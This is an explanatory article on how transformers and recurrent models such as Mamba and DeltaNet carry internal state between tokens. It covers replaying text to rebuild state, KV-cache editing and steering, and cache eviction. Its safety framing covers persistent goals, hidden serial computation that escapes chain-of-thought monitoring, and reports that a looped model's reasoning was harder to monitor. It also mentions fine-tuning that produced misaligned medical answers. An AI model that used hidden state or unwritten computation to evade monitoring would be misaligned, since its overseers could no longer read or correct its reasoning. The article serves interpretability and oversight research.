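# Where transformers and recurrent language models keep persistent internal state

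## What a language model carries from one token to the next

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Each new token has to fit the ones before it, so the model must carry information forward. It carries both the text itself and an internal state, called its carried state, made up of numbers it computed at earlier tokens and keeps for later ones. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, adds to this state at every token, while a recurrent model such as Mamba rewrites a state of fixed size each time.

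Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has a longer history with recurrent models than its present tools suggest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to work such as Elman's 1991 study, which followed the hidden state of a simple recurrent network through a sentence word by word, and to studies from 2015 and 2016 that found single neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and line lengths. Much of the field moved to transformers when they arrived, and the paper lists the transfer of methods beyond transformers among the open problems. For AI safety, the practical worry is a persistent goal, roughly an internal condition that keeps directing a model's output toward one outcome over many tokens. If a model had one, would a small state of fixed size make it easier or harder to find and suppress?

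### How the parts fit together

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. They normally stay fixed while the model is in use, and every conversation uses the same weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights and a particular text, and they change with every token.

To process a token, a language model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector (the block output) and adds that output to the vector. This vector, updated at each layer, is called the residual stream. In Qwen3.8, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2026, it holds 8,192 numbers and passes through 92 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, about 248,000 of them in Qwen3.8. The software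 samples a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds it into the model as the next input.

Much of the computation inside a layer involves only the current token. Layers bring in information from earlier tokens through attention or recurrence. An attention layer stores two vectors for each token, a key and a value, in the KV cache. At the current token, it scores the stored keys for relevance and takes in a weighted mix of the values. A recurrent layer keeps one array of numbers, the recurrent state, which it updates from the current token and then reads out. It doesn't store past tokens separately, so it can use only the information about them that remains in the array.

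In both transformers and recurrent language models, what layer 10 stores at one token is available to layer 10 at the next, and through it to the layers above, but not to the layers below. Information from the top layer gets back to the bottom only through the chosen token, which is why it matters so much whether a model writes its reasoning down.

### Weights, state and text

A user might start a long conversation by telling a language model to answer only in French, then write two hundred messages in English. If the model still replies in French, where is the instruction stored?

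The user's request for French is not stored in the weights. Through training, the weights hold French grammar, French vocabulary and a general tendency to follow instructions, and they would be the same if the user had asked for Dutch. Another conversation running on the same weights at the same moment contains no trace of the request. Somebody would have to change the weights to store the request there, and it would then apply in every conversation.

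It is in the text, at the top, where anyone can read it.

The instruction to reply in French is also in the carried state. In a transformer, the keys and values from the instruction's tokens are still in the cache, and the model can use them directly when it replies to message 200. The instruction also influenced later cache entries, because the model could attend to it when computing them. In Mamba, the instruction changed the recurrent state, and every token since has changed that state again. The state must still contain something that makes a French reply more likely, but this need not be left over from the original request. The model also processes each French reply, and two hundred of them are strong evidence that the next should be in French.

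### Rebuilding the state by replay

For a given model, the tokens so far fix the carried state. Write *x*ₜ for the token at position *t*, *θ* for the weights and *S*ₜ for the carried state after that token. Transformers and recurrent models both fit the same form:

*S*ₜ = *f*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ; *θ*), with the same *S*₀ at the start of every conversation.

In a transformer, *f* keeps the old entries and appends new ones, while in Mamba it overwrites the old state. In both cases, unrolling the formula back to the start leaves only the weights and the tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₜ on the right-hand side. Sampling a token introduces randomness, but the text records the outcome because the sampled token is added to it.

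Anyone who has the weights and the complete text can therefore recover the model's state at any point by running the text through the model again. If the layers computed something at token 500 that never appeared in the text, the replay computes it again. An investigator can also alter the text before replaying it. For example, removing the request for French but keeping the two hundred replies shows what the replies alone contribute to the state. A replay recovers the same numbers but doesn't explain what they mean, and an innocent-looking text can still put a model into a state that nobody would guess from reading the text.

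Rebuilding the state by replay requires the complete text, but users often see only part of it. Reasoning models write out intermediate work in ordinary tokens, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes in an article on looped transformers that OpenAI has hidden most of this text from users since its first reasoning model. Qwen3.8 by default keeps the reasoning from earlier messages in its context. Replaying only the visible transcript would omit the reasoning tokens and produce a different state.

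Replay also matters more in practice for recurrent models. At token 5,000, a transformer still has its state from token 500, as the first 500 entries of the cache, but a recurrent layer has overwritten its state from that point. SemiAnalysis' *Recurrent state* explains that the live state is lost as soon as the request continues, so server software has to save a checkpoint to reuse an earlier state. Without one, it has to run the text again.

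Several of the commands NVIDIA (2026) gives for running Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with Mamba layers, make the server store the recurrent state as 16-bit numbers, rounding each one up or down at random. Two replays of the same text can therefore end in slightly different states unless the random draws also match. This doesn't matter for most purposes, but an experiment that depends on tiny differences between states would have to control for it.

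### When the text is gone

Replay no longer helps once someone discards the text and keeps the state. For example, a service could save the recurrent state at the end of the French conversation, delete the transcript and load the state the next morning. The model would continue answering in French, and the only remaining evidence of why would be an array of numbers. A saved KV cache raises the same problem, although it at least has separate entries for separate tokens.

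Systems that keep their memory in text avoid this. When an agent's conversation gets too long, it can write a summary and continue from that. The instruction about French survives only if the summary includes it, in which case it is readable and replaying the summary rebuilds the new state. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, an AI safety organisation's proposal for measuring how much hidden computation a model can do, makes the same distinction. By its measure, summaries and memories in text add nothing to the hidden computation, but stored activations that a model feeds back into later sessions do. Redwood Research says future models might use such activations.

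Some cases fall in between. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, mentions a technique called Prefix Sliding, which keeps the initial prompt and the last several thousand reasoning tokens and discards many of those in the middle. If a server drops the middle entries from the cache and leaves the later ones unchanged, the later ones still reflect the dropped tokens, so replaying the shortened text will not reproduce them. Test-time training goes further and updates the weights during a conversation. Weights and state are then no longer clearly separate, and a replay has to start from the original weights and repeat every update.

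### Recurrence across tokens and across layers

The word "recurrent" covers two largely unrelated designs. Model families such as Mamba and RWKV are recurrent across tokens, meaning that each layer carries its state from one token to the next. A looped transformer is recurrent across layers, meaning that it runs each token's vector through the same layers several times before producing any output.

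Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 with 22 transformer blocks (a block is one attention layer with its accompanying parts). The vector goes through all 22 blocks twice in order, which makes 44 block applications from 22 sets of weights. Looping saves memory on weights but not on the carried state. The vector enters block 1 with different values on the second pass, so its keys and values differ too, and each pass needs its own entries in the KV cache. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, which halved its size but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches.

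A looped transformer therefore keeps an instruction the same way any other transformer does, in the text and in a growing cache. Looping adds computation between one written token and the next. Redwood Research measures this computation as serial depth, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another without passing through readable text. Running the whole stack *k* times between tokens multiplies the serial depth by *k*.

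Mamba adds less depth on this measure than a classic recurrent network does. In a classic recurrent network, each state depends on the one before it, so processing a thousand tokens takes a thousand sequential steps. Mamba is a state-space model, whose update rule is linear in the state. Two successive linear updates combine into one, so a computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and cover a thousand tokens in about ten rounds. Redwood Research therefore counts the added depth as logarithmic in the number of tokens, even when the software runs Mamba one token at a time.

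Some experimental designs send internal state from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, forms its next input by blending the previous token's final vector with the newly sampled token. Hidden computation can then build on itself throughout a conversation without being written out as text. Redwood Research considers scaled-up versions of this design especially concerning. A replay would still rebuild the state, but the chain of unwritten steps behind it could be very long.

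### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Looping became news in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used a looped transformer, and Kahn collected the alarmed reactions of safety researchers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which limits the depth but doesn't confirm that the model loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but points out that twice as many ordinary blocks would also fit the statement. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* puts the number of loops at three or four, a guess based on Pachocki's remark. Pachocki's September 6 essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), gives several reasons why monitoring the chain of thought is becoming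 less reliable, but does not include looping among them.

If the reporting is right, Astra, like Nanbeige and unlike Mamba, passes nothing from one token to the next beyond what an ordinary transformer passes. Astra still writes a chain of thought, so Kahn's article goes too far in describing the final answer as a looped model's only natural-language output. Looping does add unwritten computation before each token of that chain, and whether this has made the written reasoning less informative is disputed. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Raschka sees no evidence that looping is the root cause, since shorter reasoning could explain the drop. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth playing a significant part. At equal depth, the loop itself gives little reason for concern,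 because 32 layers run twice do about as much hidden computation as 64 layers run once. The stronger worry in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* is that a developer could later increase the number of loops with little or no retraining.

### Which current models are hybrids

Many recent open models use both kinds of layer, so they keep both a KV cache and a recurrent state. Raschka remarks in *Hybrid attention* that the ratio of the two kinds is more informative than the label "hybrid". Qwen3.8 has 69 recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) and 23 attention layers, with one attention layer after every three recurrent ones. Qwen describes the design as built on that of Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid.

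NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from August 2026, interleaves Mamba-2 layers with mixture-of-experts layers and adds a few attention layers. The mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their weights for each token and carry nothing forward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a much larger NVIDIA model, with 550 billion weights, that is also a Mamba-attention hybrid. Kimi-K3 has DeltaNet layers too, according to Redwood Research. Alibaba has since released Qwen4-Max in November and a smaller open Qwen4 model in December. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports changes to attention in the November release, so the Qwen4 models may not share Qwen3.8's layout.

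A hybrid model stores the request for French in both its recurrent states and its key-value cache. If an experimenter erased every recurrent state in Qwen3.8, the instruction's keys and values would remain in 23 attention layers.

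## The transformer's cache of keys and values

Each token of the request to reply in French has its own keys and values in the cache, so an experimenter knows which token produced them and can change them without changing the rest. It takes experiments to find out what information they contain and whether the same information is also stored elsewhere.

### How a token writes an entry and later tokens read it

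Transformers use versions of the attention formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the design. An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side, each with three matrices of learned weights, *Q*, *K* and *V*. When token *t* arrives, a head multiplies the token's residual stream vector, written *h*ₜ here, by each matrix and gets three shorter vectors:

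*q*ₜ = *Q h*ₜ (the query), *k*ₜ = *K h*ₜ (the key), *v*ₜ = *V h*ₜ (the value).

The head appends the key and the value to the cache. It needs the query only for the current token and then discards it. Next, it compares the query with every key in the cache, including the one it has just added:

*s*ₜⱼ = *q*ₜ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

Here *j* is the position of a cached token and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The score is high when the query and the key point in similar directions. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products, which could push almost all the weight onto one token early in training. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores at a similar scale for any head size (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

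The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the cached values in those proportions:

*a*ₜⱼ = exp(*s*ₜⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*s*ₜᵢ)

*o*ₜ = Σⱼ *a*ₜⱼ *v*ⱼ

If three cached tokens have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so most of the output comes from the first token's value. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to the residual stream. If a head's query at message 200 matches the key stored for the word "French", that word's value contributes directly to the new token's vector, however many tokens lie in between.

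*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) divides inference into two stages. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. During decoding, it generates the reply one token at a time and adds an entry to the cache for each. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the whole history for each new token.

### Why the layout helps an investigator

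Because the cache has a separate entry for each token in each layer, an experimenter can test specific hypotheses. For example, setting layer 12's attention weight on one token to zero shows whether the output depends on what layer 12 reads from that token.

The model also never rewrites an entry. A token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so later tokens can't affect its key or value. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) proves this layer by layer. In the first layer, an entry depends only on the token and its position. If the vectors leaving one layer don't depend on later tokens, neither do the entries that the next layer computes from them. Pustovit also tested 700 questions that require combining facts from several passages, 500 with Qwen3-8B and 200 with Llama-3.1-8B. Loading the passages as a precomputed cache gave exactly the same answers as putting their text in the prompt.

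Heads find entries by position as well as content. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key, but not the values, by angles proportional to the token's position. In the dot product of a query and a key, only the difference between the two rotations remains, so the score depends on how far apart the tokens are.

### The size of the cache in Pythia-2.8b

Pythia-2.8b belongs to a suite of open transformers that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built for research. It has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 2,560 numbers. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) lists 32 heads per layer with 80 numbers each, which again makes 2,560, so each layer stores a key and a value of that total length for every token:

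32 layers × 2 vectors × 2,560 numbers = 163,840 numbers per token

Pythia was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. At that length, the cache holds 335,544,320 numbers, roughly an eighth as many as the model has weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 670 megabytes. Mamba's state is the same size after 2,048 tokens as after one.

Many newer transformers store less per token because several query heads share one set of keys and values. Their caches still grow in proportion to the length of the text.

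### Copies in later entries

A token's cache entries can hold information from other tokens. For example, when a model processes the full stop after "Answer only in French", it can copy the instruction into the full stop's vector, and the layers above will then store it in the full stop's entries.

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested whether replacing a fact's cached keys and values changes a model's decision. The prompts combined a rule with a changeable fact. One rule allowed a customer to cancel an order only if its status was "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" should change the model's decision from cancelling to refusing. Li replaced the keys and values for the status with those for the new status and left all later entries unchanged. In Llama-3.1-8B, this did not move the decision toward the new answer at all. Recomputing everything after the status produced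 the full change.

A few later tokens, mostly punctuation and line breaks, accounted for much of the effect. In tests on two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, transplanting the entries at the eight most influential positions produced 74 to 79% of the change, while transplanting those at eight random positions produced at most 3.5%. Li also kept the status the same and changed a word in the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Transplanting the later entries again transferred the new decision, so they must contain the model's conclusion as well as any copy of the status.

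Li summarizes the status's own entries as driving less than 1% of the decision, which is too strong as a general rule. In Mistral-7B, replacing them produced about 14% of the change. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, replacing them was enough on its own to change the decision, because the model read the status again while reasoning. The conclusion was also less concentrated in the replication on Gemma-2 and Mistral, where replacing entries at random positions produced 48% of the change, compared with 95% for the best eight positions.

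Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, found similar traces with a different method. One of their 600 invented histories named Mike Mignola of Dark Horse Comics as the creator of the character Abe Sapien, then replaced him with Andrew Stanton of Pixar. The researchers blocked all attention to the old record and asked who had employed the original creator. Dark Horse Comics still appeared in the text, but the model could no longer directly read the link to it.

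Three models nevertheless answered 74 to 82% of such questions about the past correctly. When Zhou and colleagues also recomputed the later entries with the old record hidden, accuracy fell to 33% in Qwen3-4B, 60% in Llama-3.2-3B and 45% in Qwen3-32B. Shifting the existing entries to new positions without recomputing them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. The information the models lost was therefore in the content of the later entries. It also interfered with questions about the present, which both Qwen models answered better after the recomputation.

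Such traces can survive even when the only cache entries kept are from an apparently unrelated passage. In a small test, *KV-Repurpose* (2026) put a person's name before a passage, processed both and kept only the passage's cache entries. A model using those entries could still give the name in 35 of 100 cases.

Erasing the cached keys and values for the instruction "Answer only in French" would not reliably remove its effect, because later entries may also carry information about it. An experimenter would also have to recompute every later entry. Even then, the French replies would remain in the text and could lead the model to keep answering in French.

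### Trained behaviour that acts through the cache

Some of what a model learns in training also reaches its output through the cache. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, changes the model's weights. The new weights can affect a reply by changing the entries the model stores as it reads the prompt, or by changing how it generates the answer. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated these effects by having one version of a model process the prompt and another generate from the resulting cache. This is a form of activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces an internal value with one from another run to test whether the output depends on that value.

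The researchers fine-tuned three models for 12 tasks each. When a model was fine-tuned to always answer in German, its cache was enough to make the original model answer in German, and the fine-tuned model mostly stopped doing so when it used the original model's cache. Broader tendencies transferred less. Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to other questions 7.2% of the time. The original model never did so by itself, but it did 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both the prompt and the answer so far. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed format mostly did not transfer, so they depended on the changed weights during generation.

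Much of the transferable effect came from a few positions, especially in the system prompt and among the fixed markers between speakers' messages. These tokens were the same in every training example, which may be why training stored the behaviour there. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3.5-4B, a hybrid in which 24 of 32 layers are recurrent and most of the transferred "cache" is recurrent state. All three models have at most 8 billion weights, and they seemed to rely less on the cache after stronger fine-tuning.

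### Limiting the size of the cache

In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) describe a transformer's cache and the state of a recurrent neural network (RNN) with one formula. They treat a layer's state as a matrix with *g*(*t*) rows after *t* tokens. A classic RNN has *g*(*t*) = 1, a single row that it updates at every token, while a transformer has *g*(*t*) = *t*, one row for each token so far. Setting *g*(*t*) = min(*t*, *k*) limits the cache to *k* entries, which turns the transformer into a recurrent model with a bounded state.

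Once the cache is full, the software needs a rule for evicting entries. The simplest is a sliding window, which drops the oldest entry. StreamingLLM also keeps the first few tokens, because models give them a lot of attention whatever they contain. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. Oren and colleagues' rule, TOVA, drops the entry that receives the least attention from the current token.

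When TOVA kept 512 of 4,096 entries, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rose by less than 0.4 points on books. TOVA had to keep more of the cache for tasks that depended on particular details, such as answering questions about scientific papers, where it needed about half the cache to come within one point of the full model's score. For generated stories, GPT-4 rated the full model's version better in 47% of comparisons when TOVA kept 256 entries and in 6% when it kept 1,024.

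Between 73 and 76% of the entries TOVA kept were recent. It kept the first token to the end, and kept punctuation and possessive endings much longer than average. The conclusions in Li's study were also located largely at punctuation tokens, which may partly explain why punctuation was kept longer, though Oren and colleagues did not test this. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) likewise finds that many tokens are useful for only part of a reply, while delimiters stay useful for longer.

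*BellowsKV* (2026) points out that evicting cache entries differs from other ways of saving memory in that no later query can recover a dropped token. The information may still survive elsewhere. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) gave five transformers a secret code, followed it with filler text and kept only the latest 512 cache entries. They then asked for the code and scored four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%.

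Just after the code's own entries became unavailable, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama-3.1-8B, 97% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Meta's Muse Glimmer. The models were close to guessing when they reprocessed the last 512 tokens from the text, so later cache entries had kept the code after it left the window. In the hardest version, the instruction identifying the code came at least 512 tokens before the code, and both had left the cache by the time of the question. Muse Glimmer still averaged 63% and Mistral 40%, while the other three were near chance. DeLise and Cromelin note that Muse Glimmer and Mistral are the two models originally designed with sliding windows, but the five differ in too many other ways to show that this is the cause.

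A sliding window limits how far information can travel, which a true recurrent layer does not. Each time attention passes information from an earlier token to a later one, the information also moves up a layer. With *L* layers and a window of *W* tokens, it can travel at most *L*(*W* − 1) tokens, which is 16,352 tokens for 32 layers and a window of 512. Beyond that, it survives only if the model has written it into the text. A recurrent layer passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so it has no such limit, although later updates may erase the information before it has traveled that far. TOVA has no fixed limit either, because it can keep an old entry indefinitely.

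Unlike a recurrent state, a bounded cache also still consists of separate entries, each with a known position.

### Editing keys and values to steer a model

Researchers have also edited the cache to change how a model behaves. The usual tool is a steering vector, a direction they add to internal activations. They find one by running the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest and averaging the differences between the activations.

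Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues used this approach to make small models reason step by step in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025). They used pairs of prompts, one containing worked examples with reasoning and the other giving only the answers. They computed one steering vector for keys and one for values in every layer, and added them once, at the last token of the prompt, before the model started its answer.

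That single edit lengthened Llama-3.1-8B's answers from an average of 156 tokens to 297, longer than when the prompt asked the model to think step by step. Accuracy improved less consistently. It was higher with the edit than without it in 20 of the 24 combinations of six models and four benchmarks, but higher than with the step-by-step prompt in only 13. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, no model gained as much as one point and two got worse. Llama-3.1-70B gained 7.4 points on a set of harder mathematics problems, where the step-by-step prompt lowered its score.

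Pustovit edited only the values, across the whole cached prompt. The steering vector came from 30 pairs of code examples, each with one careful about errors and one careless. Pustovit had the models write code for 15 tasks and counted defensive patterns such as error handling, on a scale from 0 to 9. The score rose from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama-3.1-8B. Putting the examples in the prompt worked better, with scores of 3.67 and 3.80.

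In Qwen3-8B, editing 12 middle layers out of 36 had the same effect as editing all of them, while editing the last third did almost nothing. In Llama, editing only the middle layers also had nearly the full effect. When the edit was one and a half times the best strength, only 20% of the code Qwen3-8B wrote was syntactically valid.

Pustovit's first attempt had changed the keys as well, and only 27% of the outputs remained coherent. Rotary embeddings could explain this, because they rotate keys differently at each position, so subtracting one key from another mixes content with position. Belitsky and colleagues did edit keys without trouble, but at a single token and with a small coefficient. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy hardly changed as they varied that coefficient between 0 and 0.4, so the value edit may account for most of the effect.

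A third method adds entries to the cache without changing the existing ones. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, turned short reminders into keys and values and inserted them into a few layers, 5 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They tested the method on conversations in which the requested style changed midway, and scored how much closer the replies were to the new style than to the old one. The inserted reminder scored 0.82, compared with 0.44 for a written instruction and 0.53 for a conventional steering vector, but reduced the quality of the replies somewhat. In Llama-3.1-8B, the conventional steering vector did slightly better. The reminder never appears in the transcript, so replaying the text would rebuild the cache without it.

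### Why one edit affects many later tokens

If an experimenter adds a vector *δ* to the value that an attention head has stored at position *j*, the head's output at a later token *t* changes by *a*ₜⱼ*δ*, where *a*ₜⱼ is the attention weight on that position. The edited value stays in the cache, so the same thing happens at every later token that attends to it. Changing a key affects the output less directly, by altering the attention score for position *j*. Because the weights must sum to one, this also changes the weight on every other position.

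Conventional activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream of the current token. The model computes a new residual stream for the next token, so experimenters usually repeat the edit at every token. But a single edit can have a lasting effect, because the layers above it compute the token's cached keys and values from the altered residual stream. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) isolates this effect with a one-time edit just before a model's answer. The model wrote the digit 1 with or without the edit, but the edit still influenced what came next. Swapping the altered cached values in layers 30 to 35 accounted for about 54% of the effect, and swapping the keys accounted for about 14%.

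An edit to the cache also spreads, as the order status did in Li's experiment. When the model processes a later token, it reads the edited value, and the layers above store the result in that token's own keys and values. The edit may also change which words the model writes, and those words influence the rest of the reply. The direct effect can weaken as the conversation grows, because attention is divided among more entries. Restoring the original value stops the direct effect but doesn't remove what was already stored in later tokens' keys and values. To remove that, the experimenter has to recompute the cache from the edited position onward, and also change the text if the edit altered any of the model's words.

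## The fixed-size recurrent state of Mamba and its relatives

At every token, a Mamba layer shrinks what is already in its state and adds something new. Whatever remains of an earlier request to reply in French is therefore mixed with traces of all the other tokens, and the state has no separate entries that an experimenter could restore or recompute.

### The update and the readout

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, designed a layer that starts by widening the residual stream vector. In Mamba-2.8b, it turns 2,560 numbers into 5,120, called channels, and each channel has its own small state of 16 numbers. For one channel, the update and the readout are:

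*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ *x*ₜ

*y*ₜ = *C*ₜ · *h*ₜ + *D* *x*ₜ

From here on, *h* stands for the recurrent state, not for the residual stream vector as in the attention formulas. The other terms are:

- *x*ₜ, the channel's input at the current token, is a single number.
- *A*ₜ holds 16 retention factors between 0 and 1. Each one multiplies one number in the state, so the 16 numbers never mix with one another.
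- *B*ₜ holds 16 numbers that set how much of the input goes into each place in the state.
- *C*ₜ holds 16 numbers that weight the state when the layer reads it out.
- *D* is one learned number for the channel, the same at every token.

The layer multiplies each output *y*ₜ by a gate computed from the current token, then projects the 5,120 results back to 2,560 numbers, which form the block's output.

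The term *D* *x*ₜ goes directly from input to output without entering the state. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* describes it as a modified skip connection. If an experimenter sets the whole state to zero, *D* *x*ₜ still reaches the output. Patching the block output replaces both the current token's own contribution and whatever the state carried, so an effect from such a patch doesn't show that the information was in the state. To show that, the experimenter has to edit the state *h* directly.

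### How the step size sets what the layer keeps and writes

In older state-space models such as S4, *A*, *B* and *C* are the same at every token. Mamba computes *B*ₜ, *C*ₜ and a step size, Δₜ, from the current token. (The Gradient's article lists *A* and *D* as depending on the token too, but *D* is fixed and *A* varies only through Δ.) The weights contain 16 negative numbers for each channel, written *A* without a subscript, and the layer combines them with the step size:

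*A*ₜ = exp(Δₜ *A*)

It also multiplies what it writes by Δₜ, a factor already included in the *B*ₜ of the update above. The name "step size" comes from models of systems that change continuously, where Δ is how long the system runs on one input before the next arrives.

For a number in the state with *A* = −1, if Δₜ is 0.001, the layer keeps 99.9% of the old value and scales the new input by 0.001, so the token barely changes it. If Δₜ is 2, the layer keeps 13.5% and scales the input by 2, which largely replaces the old value. A model could learn a small Δ for a filler word such as "um" and a large one for the start of an unrelated document.

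In the simplest case, with one number per channel, Gu and Dao show that the update becomes a weighted average:

*h*ₜ = (1 − *g*ₜ) *h*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ *x*ₜ

Here *g*ₜ is between 0 and 1 and grows with Δₜ. The layer gives weight to the new input by taking the same amount from the old state. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mamba-3* that Mamba's released code uses a simpler formula for writing to the state than the original paper does, so the trade-off is only approximate in practice. The two formulas nearly agree when Δ is small. At Δ = 0.1, the paper's formula scales the input by 0.095 and the code's by 0.1.

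Gu and Dao tested whether choosing Δ, *B* and *C* token by token helps on a copying task, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random among filler. The Mamba design reached 56.4% accuracy with S4's fixed parameters and 99.8% with parameters computed from each token. A model can't solve this task by keeping track of time alone, because the gaps between the relevant tokens vary.

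### How quickly a trace decays

If a layer keeps a fraction *r* of a stored value at every token, the fraction left after *n* tokens is *r*ⁿ. With *r* = 0.9, 0.5% is left after 50 tokens, while with *r* = 0.999, 37% is left after 1,000.

Small differences in retention near 1 therefore have large effects. If the two hundred messages in the French conversation come to 10,000 tokens, a retention of 0.999 per token leaves about 0.005% of what the layer first wrote, while 0.9999 leaves 37%. A later layer could still amplify the small value that remains, but it becomes unreadable when rounding errors or larger values written afterwards obscure it.

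Mamba starts training with a wide range of decay rates. Gu and Dao initialize the step size Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, and the 16 values of *A* in each channel to −1, −2 and so on down to −16. At *A* = −1, a number in the state keeps a fraction of its value between about 0.90 and 0.999 at each token. At *A* = −16, the range is 0.20 to 0.98. Training changes these values, and in the trained model the fraction also varies from token to token. A number can persist through a very long text if Δ stays near zero, but a single token with a large Δ can erase it.

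Because the update only scales and adds, an investigator who records the retention factors during a run can calculate exactly how much of one token's write is left at any later point:

*h*ₜ = Σⱼ (*A*ₜ *A*ₜ₋₁ ⋯ *A*ⱼ₊₁) *B*ⱼ *x*ⱼ

The formula accounts for everything in the layer's state, but it doesn't show where the information first came from. Suppose a request for French appears at token 3, and layer 5 still carries it at token 500 and passes it up through the residual stream. Layer 10 may then write it into its own state, and the formula will attribute that write to token 500. The same thing happens in a transformer when later cache entries hold copies of earlier information.

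### The short convolution

Mamba layers have a second, very brief memory. Before an input reaches the state update, the layer blends it with the inputs from the last few tokens in the same channel. In the released Mamba models, this short convolution covers four tokens:

*x*ₜ = φ(*w*₀ *u*ₜ + *w*₁ *u*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂ *u*ₜ₋₂ + *w*₃ *u*ₜ₋₃ + *b*)

Here *u* is the channel's value before blending, the weights *w* and the constant *b* are learned and stay the same at every token, and φ is a simple nonlinear function. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) calls the result a local memory that feeds the state update.

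An input stays in this memory for three more tokens and then drops out completely, whereas its effect on the recurrent state fades gradually. To compute the blend, the model must store the last three values of every channel, so these are part of its carried state along with *h*. A service that saves a conversation and restores only *h* will get the next three tokens slightly wrong. Transplanting only *h* from one run into another leaves the recipient's last three inputs in place, which could matter when the information of interest is only a token or two old.

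As with sliding-window attention, information can travel further with each layer. Across 64 layers, the convolutions alone could carry it up to 192 tokens. They also play a part in how Mamba looks things up in its context, which the next section covers.

### How other designs write to their states

The main successors of Mamba arrange the state as a matrix, which makes it work like a small lookup table. Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, groups 64 or 128 channels into a head. The channels of a head share one retention factor *a*ₜ, so the whole update for a head is:

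*H*ₜ = *a*ₜ *H*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ

The vector *v*ₜ contains the inputs of the head's channels, and *k*ₜ corresponds to *B*ₜ. The product *v*ₜ *k*ₜᵀ is a matrix with one row for each number in *v*ₜ and one column for each number in *k*ₜ. Multiplying the state by a vector similar to *k*ₜ returns approximately *v*ₜ, so *k*ₜ and *v*ₜ act as a key and a value. Unlike a transformer's cache, which stores keys and values separately, the state adds all these products together in one matrix.

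A value can be read back without interference only if its key is at right angles to the other keys. Keys with 128 numbers can point in at most 128 such directions. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that beyond this limit, keys collide and a purely additive state returns mixtures of values. Decay frees up space, but Mamba-2 can't erase one association without shrinking everything else in the same head by the same factor.

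DeltaNet instead corrects the value stored under a key. It first reads out what the state currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the difference:

*H*ₜ = *H*ₜ₋₁ + βₜ (*v*ₜ − *H*ₜ₋₁ *k*ₜ) *k*ₜᵀ

DeltaNet computes the writing strength βₜ, between 0 and 1, from the current token. Suppose the state holds the value 3 under a key of length one, and the layer writes 5 under the same key. An additive state with no decay would return 8, and Mamba-2 with a retention of 0.9 would return 7.7. DeltaNet would return 5 if βₜ is 1, and 4 if it is 0.5. Values under keys at right angles to this one don't change, but those under similar keys partly change. If another key overlaps with this one by half, a correction of +2 shifts its value by +1.

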